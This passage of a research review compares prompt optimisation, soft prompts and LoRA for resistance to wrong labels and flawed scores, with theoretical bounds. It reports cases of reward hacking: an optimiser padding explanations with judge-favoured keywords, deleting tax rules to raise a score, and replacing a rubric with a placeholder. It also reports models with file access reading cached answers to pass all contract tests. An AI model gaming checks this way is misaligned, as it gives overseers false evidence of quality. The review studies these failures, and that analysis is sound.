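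In the compliance tasks, the system had to decide whether a clause broke a rule, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer, but gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

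The two percentages probably don't come from the same set of cases. A single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both, and the compliance test sets have at most 19 each. Three out of 13 would give 23.1%, for example, and 12 out of 15 would give 80.0%. Wahi may have combined several test sets or left out some cases, but doesn't give the counts. The rise is still too large to put down to one or two borderline explanations, but its exact size is less certain.

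Another failure began with wrong labels. A bug in the data pipeline marked clauses as compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled "compliant". The system correctly reported the omission, and the judge counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score but made the system worse at checking compliance.

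When a soft prompt is trained on CLIP, a mislabelled photo contributes one gradient among hundreds, and the others largely outweigh it. In text prompt optimisation, by contrast, a language model can read a single failed case and write a general rule in response. The test sets are also tiny, with 9 to 19 cases, so one case changes the score by between 5 and 11 percentage points.

Wahi responded with a system called PROCTOR, which separates the job of proposing a change from the jobs of reviewing and applying it. It keeps a change p to the current prompt S only if

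$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where S ⊕ p is the changed prompt and R is the pass rate on the training cases. This rule caught one change that reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But it could not by itself have caught the keyword preamble or the deleted tax rules, because both raised the measured score. Testing on new cases doesn't necessarily help either. If the same judge grades them, it will reward the same keywords.

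PROCTOR also gives some evidence of how much people can learn from reading prompts. A language model reviews the text of each change before the system applies it. Over about fifty rounds, it approved six changes that then lowered the pass rate, even though it could read their full text. A careful human might do better, but the leftovers in Biddulph and Carroll's sanitised prompts suggest that the problem isn't unique to automatic reviewers.

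Some of the hacking in the report didn't involve the prompt. In early runs, the models could open files, and they found cached results that contained the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one contract test, compared with 68.1% without file access. One faulty case exposed the exploit, because passing it required the model to flag a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. A frozen model with the right tools can evidently cheat without training, and nothing in an optimised prompt would reveal it.

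All of this comes from one author, Wahi, describing his own system, and outsiders cannot reproduce it because the prompts and data are not public. Most results are from single runs. The account is also inconsistent in places. In one incident, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the measured error fell because the software filled in a default score of 3. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, but also lists it among 13 problems that the automatic checks stopped.

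One clear case is enough for a report like this to show that text prompts exploit flawed scores in real work, but not how often they do. Because Wahi didn't train any weights, the report also can't show whether doing so would have been better or worse.

### Soft prompts, which nobody can read

Soft prompts, like text prompts, leave the model's weights frozen, but people can't read them. Xu and colleagues started their soft prompts from ordinary sentences, such as advice to split a problem into separate cases, and then trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. After training, the original sentences described only the starting point. The researchers had to examine the model's answers to find out what the prompts did, for instance by counting how often each one led to equations or checking. A model with updated weights would have needed a similar examination.

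A soft prompt is easy to remove, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But nobody can edit its vectors as one would a paragraph of text, deleting the part that makes the model exploit the reward and keeping the part that helps.

Xu and colleagues compared training soft prompts with training all the weights, using GRPO and the same final-answer reward for both. They trained on MATH, a set of maths problems, and tested on MATH-500, which is similar, and on problems from the AMC competitions. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts, in per cent.

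| Model | MATH-500, untrained | MATH-500, soft prompts | MATH-500, all weights | AMC, untrained | AMC, soft prompts | AMC, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.85 | 34.80 | 47.55 | 35.28 | 35.38 | 22.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.00 | 43.45 | 59.80 | 22.83 | 39.64 | 9.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.65 | 40.20 | 65.30 | 18.58 | 33.36 | 47.46 |

Soft prompts gained much less than training all the weights on MATH-500, the test closest to the training data. On AMC, training all the weights made the two smaller models worse, while soft prompts did not. With the largest model, training all the weights was far better on both tests.

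Most of the soft prompts' gains on AMC came from their starting sentences, not from reinforcement learning. Without any training, those sentences raised Qwen3-4B to 35.22% and Qwen3-8B to 31.15%. Xu and colleagues also overstate one result. They write that reinforcement learning on the soft prompts raised the smallest model's chance of solving an AMC problem within four attempts from 46.04% to 69.22%, but 46.04% is the score of the model with all its weights trained. The untrained model scored 68.22%, so the improvement was one percentage point.

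The drops in AMC scores resemble the damage that full fine-tuning can do on shifted data, and are not evidence of reward hacking. The tests check final answers, as the reward does, so they can't show whether either method trained the model to reach correct answers through bad reasoning. The study examined whether soft prompts could make a model try a wider range of solutions, not whether the model would exploit the reward.

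Neither they nor Biddulph and Carroll trained both soft prompts and full weights on a reward with a known exploit. That experiment would show whether freezing the model limits reward hacking when the prompt is unreadable. It would need fairly little compute, since Xu and colleagues ran all of their training on a single graphics card, and Hinted MMLU would supply a suitable reward. The comparison would have to be between models that had reached the same proxy reward, because otherwise the weaker optimiser would look safer only because it had achieved less.

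The result may well depend on how complicated the exploit is. Following a hint is a simple rule, and soft prompts on CLIP easily learned a simple cue on CelebA. A few trained vectors might not be able to produce a hack that takes several steps of planning unless the frozen model can already do it.

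## Mathematical analyses of what a restricted update can fit or exploit

A proof that a small update, such as a few trained vectors, can't fit random wrong labels or can't reach the behaviour that a flawed score rewards would explain some of the experimental results and show when to expect them again. Most published limits are too loose to do this, but they rule out some explanations.

### How many wrong labels LoRA can memorise

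Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives the most direct analysis of wrong labels, though for LoRA and not for prompts. It starts with a limit on memorisation. LoRA adds the product BA, which has rank r, to a frozen d × k matrix. B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, but r² of these are redundant, since doubling B and halving A, for example, leaves the product unchanged. The update can therefore vary in

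$$r(d + k) - r^2 = r(d + k - r)$$

independent ways. Steele argues that each training example imposes at least one condition on the update, so once there are more examples than this, LoRA cannot fit every possible set of labels.

Steele's language experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT whose attention matrices are 768 × 768. At rank 8, the limit for one matrix is 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 examples. But Steele applied LoRA to two matrices in each of the six layers, and adding up this count over all twelve gives 146,688 examples.

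| Rank | One matrix | Twelve matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,068 | 36,816 |
| 4 | 6,128 | 73,536 |
| 8 | 12,224 | 146,688 |
| 16 | 24,320 | 291,840 |
| 64 | 94,208 | 1,130,496 |
| All weights trained | 589,824 | 7,077,888 |

The experiments used AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, and IMDB, a set of film reviews. Steele doesn't state how many training examples they used. The standard training sets have 120,000 articles and 25,000 reviews. Even with all of these examples, the limit would have no effect on IMDB at any rank in the table, and on AG News it would matter at ranks 2 and 4 but not at rank 8.

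Results on AG News are roughly consistent with the count. After 50 epochs with noisy labels, adapters of rank 2 and 4 had not fit all the training labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close even with 40% of the labels wrong. Smaller adapters may also learn more slowly, which would produce the same result after a fixed number of epochs.

The limit can't explain the robustness that Kim and colleagues found on BERT. Their LoRA had about 147,000 trainable parameters, and SST-5 has only about 8,500 training sentences. By this count, LoRA had about 17 times the capacity needed to memorise the dataset, yet it lost far less accuracy than full fine-tuning.

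Counting parameters is also less reliable for class labels than for exact numerical outputs. The function sin(ωx) has one parameter, ω, but if its sign decides between two classes, there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which varying ω can produce every possible labelling. Steele acknowledges that the bound is only a qualitative guide for classification.

The experiments show differences between LoRA ranks, but they don't show an advantage over training all the weights because Steele did not run full fine-tuning for comparison. Steele leaves that comparison and an extension to prompt tuning for future work.

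### The best rank and the time before memorisation

A very low rank may prevent LoRA from learning the task, so Steele also derives the rank that best balances the two risks. The expected error has three parts:

$$\text{error} \approx C_1 r^{-2\alpha} + C_2\frac{rd}{n} + C_3\frac{\eta r d}{n}$$

The first part is what a rank-r update is too simple to learn, and it shrinks as r grows. The second comes from having only n examples, and the third from the wrong labels, whose share is η. The constant α describes how simple the task is, and Steele considers values between 1 and 2 typical. Minimising the sum gives a best rank proportional to

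$$\left(\frac{n}{d(1 + \eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha + 1)}$$

The best rank falls slightly as the noise rate rises. With α = 1, raising the share of wrong labels from 0 to 40% lowers it by about 11%, for instance from 8 to just over 7. Steele found a best rank of about 8 on AG News, but tested this only at 30% noise, so the experiment can't show whether the best rank falls as noise increases.

The third part of the error also disappears as the dataset grows. This is reasonable for random labeling errors, which average out, but it can't be right when most of the boxers in a dataset are labeled "bulldog", because more data would only make the wrong answer more certain.

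Steele's remaining result concerns timing. Correct labels produce gradients that mostly point the same way, while random wrong labels produce scattered ones. If 1,000 examples each contributed a gradient of length 1 and 30% had wrong labels, the 700 correct ones could add up to a length of 700 and the 300 wrong ones to only about 17 (√300). Training therefore fits the shared pattern first. Once the model has learned it, the gradients from correct labels shrink and the wrong labels have more influence. Steele estimates that memorisation takes over around the time

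$$t^* \propto \frac{1}{\gamma\sigma_r}\log\frac{1}{\eta}$$

where γ is the learning rate and σᵣ is the strength of the weakest part of the correct pattern that a rank-r update can learn. Doubling the noise rate from 20% to 40% brings this time forward by 43%.

The formula is hard to use for early stopping because it holds only up to an unknown constant, and the theorem covers only training before t*/2 and after 2t*. If t* were four epochs, the theorem would not cover training between the second and eighth epochs. The proof also assumes that the model stays close to its starting point, where its behaviour is approximately linear in its parameters.

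As written, the formula also implies that a higher rank delays memorisation. The strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on are in descending order, so a higher rank has a smaller σᵣ and a later t*. This contradicts Steele's claim that a lower rank delays memorisation, and the reported experiments, in which higher ranks memorised sooner.

This argument doesn't require frozen weights. Steele cites Liu and others (2020), who found that early stopping prevents networks from memorising wrong labels. Their finding fits the late decline of full fine-tuning on BERT.

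Steele's method, RACT, finds wrong labels by training a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on the same data and flagging examples that the larger adapter fits much better than the smaller one. With 30% symmetric noise, its F1 score (which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged) was 91.1% on AG News and 64.9% on CIFAR-10. Its classification accuracy on AG News was 91.46%, no better than the 91.53% from ordinary training.

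The proof behind RACT assumes that the number of wrong labels is far above the smaller adapter's limit and far below the larger one's. But with 30% of AG News's 120,000 articles mislabelled, there are 36,000 wrong labels, well below the smaller adapter's limit of 73,536 across twelve matrices. The detector still works, probably because the larger adapter memorises faster rather than because the smaller one has reached its limit.

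### Why the count fails for prompts on CLIP

Wu and colleagues trained CLIP prompts with 8,192 parameters on 592 pet photos, or nearly 14 parameters per photo. That is too many for the parameter count to explain the prompts' resistance to wrong labels, so the resistance must come from how the parameters affect the classes.

Consider a small change δ to the shared prompt. Let Jᵢ be the matrix that converts this change into a change in the text vector of class i. For an image vector f, and ignoring the rescaling in the cosine similarity, the difference between the scores of classes i and j changes by

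$$f^\top (J_i - J_j)\,\delta$$

If Jᵢ were the same for every class, this would always be zero, and the prompt could not change any prediction, however many parameters it had. A shared prompt can therefore memorise a wrong label only by affecting classes differently.

The structure of CLIP's text encoder limits those differences. The encoder is causal, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, and in CoOp the learned vectors come before the class name. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves by induction over the layers that, in such a model, the internal vectors at the prompt's positions depend only on the prompt. The words "boxer" and "Siamese" therefore receive the same information from the prompt at every layer. Any difference between the classes must come from the names and from how the frozen encoder combines them with that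 information.

A linear classifier has no such coupling. Each class has its own weight vector of 1,024 numbers, the length of the image vectors from CLIP's ResNet-50. There are only 592 photos, so their image vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case some set of weights fits any labeling of the photos. This is consistent with the sharp drop in accuracy of both linear classifiers on noisy pet labels.

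Training the classname tokens also removes the coupling, because changing the vector for "Siamese" changes only the Siamese text vector. Fixed names with separate context vectors for each class should be fragile for the same reason, though this combination is untested.

This algebra covers only small changes to the prompt, but a long training run can change it a lot. That may be why prompts trained for 200 epochs did much worse on noisy pet labels than prompts trained for 50.

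### What a prompt can express

Most theoretical work on prompts concerns which functions a frozen transformer can compute when the prompt can be chosen freely. Some transformers can compute almost any function given the right prompt, while others cannot fit even two examples whatever the prompt.

A transformer layer contains attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see. Adding a prompt P to an input X changes the result for a token x to

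$$\text{Att}(x, [P, X]) = (1 - \lambda)\,\text{Att}(x, X) + \lambda\,\text{Att}(x, P)$$

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Suppose a token gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three words. If a prompt takes half of the total, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%, so their proportions stay the same. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that prompts cannot change these relative weights, and conclude that prompting is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. LoRA can change them, because it can alter the matrices that compute them.

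Their analysis also covers prefix tuning, which adds learned vectors to the attention of every layer instead of only at the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) had found that vectors at the input alone performed significantly worse. Lengthening the prefix improved performance up to about 200 positions for summarising text and about 10 for describing tables, after which performance fell slightly.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) questions whether fixed attention is why prefix tuning performs badly. In its experiments, prefix tuning changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. This may be compatible with the proof, which applies within a layer for a given input, because each layer can change the input to the next.

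Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, show how severe the limit can be in a transformer with one layer. They construct two examples that end in the same token and prove that no prompt of any length can make the model give the right output for both. A simplified version uses four perpendicular directions, e₁ to e₄:

- In one example, the attention has to produce e₁, but the content alone would produce e₂.
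- In the other, it has to produce e₃, but the content alone would produce e₄.
- The prompt contributes the same vector p to both, because the token doing the attending is the same.
- To fix the first example, p has to be a combination of e₁ and −e₂. To fix the second, it has to be a combination of e₃ and −e₄. No vector can be both.

In a test with vectors of ten numbers, the error stopped falling beyond a certain prompt length. Training the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after attention, reduced the error almost to zero, as did a rank-2 LoRA on the same part. Wang and colleagues also prove that some sets of n examples require at least n prompt vectors in a one-layer model if n is smaller than the number of entries in a vector.

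A limit like this would protect a model from memorising wrong labels, but it doesn't transfer directly to CLIP. CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers, and the proof shows only that some difficult datasets exist, which may not include photos with random wrong labels. For deeper models, Wang and colleagues prove a limit only under a condition that holds when the prompt's vectors are small. When they trained prompts on LLaMA 7B, the vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off.

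### Frozen models that can do almost anything

Wang and colleagues also prove nearly the opposite for a transformer of their own design. For any required accuracy, they can build one frozen model that approximates every function in a large class, given the right prompt. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and build a model that can compute all of them. The prompt selects which one the model computes. With 100 grid points there are 100¹⁰⁰ functions, so the frozen model has to be enormous.

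*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses a special activation function in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer to reduce the number of prompt tokens that such results require. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that one attention layer with random weights and no pretraining can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. The soft prompt makes the layer imitate kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input by averaging known values at nearby points, with closer points counting more. This requires some combination of longer prompts, larger prompt vectors and a wider network.

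Kernel regression with a narrow enough kernel reproduces every label it has stored, including the wrong ones. So freezing the weights does not by itself prevent memorisation, even when the weights are random. In practice, a prompt's resistance to noise must depend on its length and size, the particular frozen model, and which prompt gradient descent finds.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* how artificial the universal constructions can be. They calculate that one construction would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two input-output pairs at the vector size of BERT-base. They instead prove limits that apply to any given transformer.

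Meyer and colleagues compare the number of usefully different prompts with the number of possible output sets. Inputs have a limited size, so a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and a change to the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much. Prompts that are very close together therefore give practically the same outputs, and only a finite number of prompts differ in any way that matters. The number of possible output sets grows exponentially with the number of examples, so it eventually far exceeds the number of usefully different prompts. They conclude that the number of examples a prompt can memorise grows at most in proportion to its length, and that each transformer has a maximum that no prompt length can exceed.

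The same reasoning gives a rough limit for class labels. A prompt with D numbers, size at most R and output precision ε can reliably produce every labelling of n images in K classes only if

$$n \log K \le D \log\frac{3LR}{\varepsilon}$$

For the CLIP prompts, D is 8,192 and K is 37. With the invented values R = 1, ε = 0.01 and L = 10, n can be as large as about 18,000, roughly thirty times the 592 pet photos. A real text encoder may well have a much larger L, which would raise the limit. So even an argument specific to prompts does not rule out memorising all 592 labels.

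*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of limit, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the current task and updates them as it processes the input. An ideal prompt supplies evidence that shifts the probability to the right hypothesis. For example, if a model was pretrained on tosses of many different coins, a prompt of mostly heads makes it predict more heads. But if every toss in pretraining was independent, no sequence of tosses would make an ideal Bayesian predictor forecast alternating heads and tails, and learning that pattern would require changing the weights.

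On this view, prompts resist random wrong labels because pretraining gives the model no hypothesis under which a particular boxer dog is a Siamese cat. Prompts would also struggle with aircraft types that pretraining barely covered, and would easily pick up a misleading cue that the model learned well in pretraining. This matches the experiments on CLIP better than any of the parameter counts do. However, Genewein and colleagues did not study wrong labels, and a soft prompt can be unlike anything in the pretraining data.

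### Text prompts and new cases

Text prompts have a limit that soft prompts lack. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only Vᴸ possible prompts of length L. A standard argument, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to every possible prompt at once, then bounds how far the average score on n random training cases can differ from the expected score on new ones. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the difference is at most

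$$\sqrt{\frac{L\log V + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every prompt, however the optimiser chose it. With ten tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 7.5 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 31 points for 592. For 19 cases, the size of the largest compliance test set in Wahi's production system, it is more than 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

Symmetric label noise weakens this guarantee without destroying it. A prompt with true accuracy a has an expected accuracy on noisy labels of

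$$(1 - \eta)\,a + \frac{\eta}{K - 1}(1 - a)$$

At 50% noise and 37 classes, the expected score is about 0.014 + 0.486a. Differences between prompts shrink by about half, but the best prompt still has the highest expected score.

The bound does not protect against systematic flaws in the score. If a judge prefers certain keywords, for example, the bound only guarantees that a prompt full of them will keep its high score on new cases.

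### Distance from the starting model

Wahi analyses flawed scores with a framework that covers weight training, prompt optimisation and best-of-n selection. In best-of-n, a frozen model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. All three methods change how often a system gives each possible answer, so Wahi measures them by how far they move those probabilities from the starting model π₀. The measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

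$$d(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when nothing has changed, and it becomes large when answers that used to be rare become common.

The proxy gap g(π) is the average score that a model gets minus the average score it deserves. If the scoring error on any single answer always lies within a range of width M, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

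Suppose the essay grader that favours "therefore" marks from 0 to 1, adds 0.1 for the word and makes no other mistakes, so M is 0.1. Suppose also that half of the original model's essays contain the word, and optimisation makes all of them contain it while changing nothing else. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, so the bound limits the gap's growth to 0.059. The gap actually grows by 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10.

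The bound is less useful when optimisation finds something rare. If only one essay in ten contained the word before optimisation, the divergence would be log 10, or 2.3, and the bound would be 0.107. This bound exceeds the grader's largest possible error, so it provides no information.

The divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With the same grader, choosing among four essays can therefore widen the gap by at most 0.056, and choosing among 16 by at most 0.096. Prompts have no comparable bound. Limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits does very little to bound its divergence, because one short instruction can change every answer. Freezing the weights limits what training can alter, but not how different the answers can become.

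Another way to compare methods is by the policies they can produce, where a policy is a rule for how likely each answer is. If method B can produce every policy that method A can, then B's largest possible proxy gap is at least as big as A's, because B can produce A's worst policy too. The hard part is proving that B can produce all of A's policies.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* provides one such case. In a causal model with suitable position encodings, a prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt, so prefix tuning's worst-case gap is at least as large as prompt tuning's. The proof does not extend to models such as BERT with two or more layers, because the prompt's positions also receive information from the input, so a fixed prefix cannot replace them. If full fine-tuning can reproduce everything a prompt can do, as Petrov and colleagues' result suggests,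 its worst-case gap is also at least as large as prompt tuning's.

But the worst case doesn't predict what an optimiser will find. It may never find the worst policy in a large set, or may quickly find a bad one in a small set. Measuring distance can't replace comparing the sets either. Wahi shows this with an example in which the original model gives each of three possible answers a probability of one third. All three are worthless, but the score wrongly gives the second answer 1 point.

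| Policy that a method can reach | Divergence | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.333 |
| Method A: 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Method B: 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Method A can move about 20 times as far as method B, but it moves away from the mistake, and its largest gap is the one the original model already had. Method B barely moves but has a larger gap.

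### Rare and common scoring errors

Wahi's larger example has five possible answers and two flawed scores. It shows where a restriction can help.

| Answer | Original probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

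The original model's answers have an average true value of 0.3085. Score A is too high for answers d and e, which the model rarely gives. Score B is too high for answer a, which is worthless and which the model gives half the time.

A flexible method, representing weight training, can shift probability between the answers in any proportion. A restricted method, representing a prompt of limited size, can shift it only along one fixed direction, from a towards e or back, and up to a limit. Wahi doesn't claim that real training or real prompts work this way.

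With score A, the flexible method raises the true value to 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 under the strongest optimisation in the example. The restricted method ends at 0.603 because it can't put most of the probability on d and e. Best-of-n peaks at 0.680 with eight samples. Wahi's formula gives about 0.29 with 100 samples, which is worse than the original model, and the value approaches 0.1 as the number of samples grows.

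With score B, the restriction doesn't help. The restricted method moves towards answer a and ends with a true value of 0.042. Wahi doesn't report a figure for the flexible method, but his formula gives about 0.095 under the strongest optimisation. The flexible method does better because it can make both a and c more likely, and c is a good answer that also has a high score, whereas the restricted method can make a more likely only by making c less likely.

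The restricted method's advantage under score A also comes from stopping sooner. It ends at a divergence of 1.22, and the flexible method ends at 2.66. If we stop the flexible method at 1.22 as well, its true value is 0.666 and its proxy score is 0.797, both higher than the restricted method's 0.603 and 0.792. The restricted method is therefore safer only if we don't know when to stop. Much the same was true of the BERT experiments with wrong labels.

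For this reason, it is worth measuring before training how often the original model uses an exploit. An exploit that requires unusual behaviour, such as a long plan to tamper with a test, resembles score A, and a small update might not reach it. Flattery or a confident tone resembles score B if the model already shows it often, because a prompt then has to change the model's behaviour very little to increase it.

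### What prompting gives up in reward

A restriction that prevents a model from exploiting a score may also prevent it from raising the score legitimately. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the reward from prompting can fall below the reward from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model's weights using a reward model learned from people's preferences. The paper's method trains a small language model, called the prompter, to rewrite each user's request, and a larger frozen model answers the rewritten version.

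Let π* be the best policy that RLHF could reach, π_F the frozen model, ρ* the trained prompter and ρ₀ the prompter before training. The reward lost by prompting, averaged over requests x, is at most

$$r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{TV}(\pi^*, \pi_F)\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot \mid x), \pi_F(\cdot \mid x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)\big]$$

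where r_max is the largest possible reward. TV is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models can give to the same set of answers. The first term is large when RLHF would change the frozen model a lot. The second measures how much the frozen model's answers change when the untrained prompter rewrites a request x as x′. The third subtracts an amount that depends on how far training moved the prompter, with λ setting the penalty for moving it.

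If r_max is 1, the two distances are 0.3 and 0.1, and the last term is 0.05, then prompting loses at most 0.35. It might lose much less, but Trivedi and colleagues leave a lower bound to future work.

They also suggest that a large enough change to the prompter could make the bound zero, so that prompting would match RLHF. But the size of that change is limited, because the prompter maximises reward minus the penalty, and so the penalty can never exceed the reward gained over the untrained prompter. If no rewritten request makes the frozen model give a better answer, the last term stays at zero.

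Trivedi and colleagues tested two prompters with two frozen models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on three datasets. GPT-4 compared Align-Pro's answers with those of the frozen model alone on 100 samples for each of the twelve combinations. Align-Pro won between 46 and 67 comparisons and lost between 23 and 46, with one combination tied. Its average reward was also higher than the frozen model's and approached that of a model trained with RLHF. The win rates don't include the RLHF model, so they don't measure how much quality prompting gave up relative to RLHF.

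The bound treats the learned reward as the goal. When the reward has flaws, some of what RLHF gains over prompting may come from exploiting them, and losing that part does no harm. In Wahi's example with score A, the restricted method finishes with a lower proxy score than the flexible one (0.79 against 0.92) but gives better answers. With score B, its proxy score is also lower (0.87 against 0.89), and its answers are worse.
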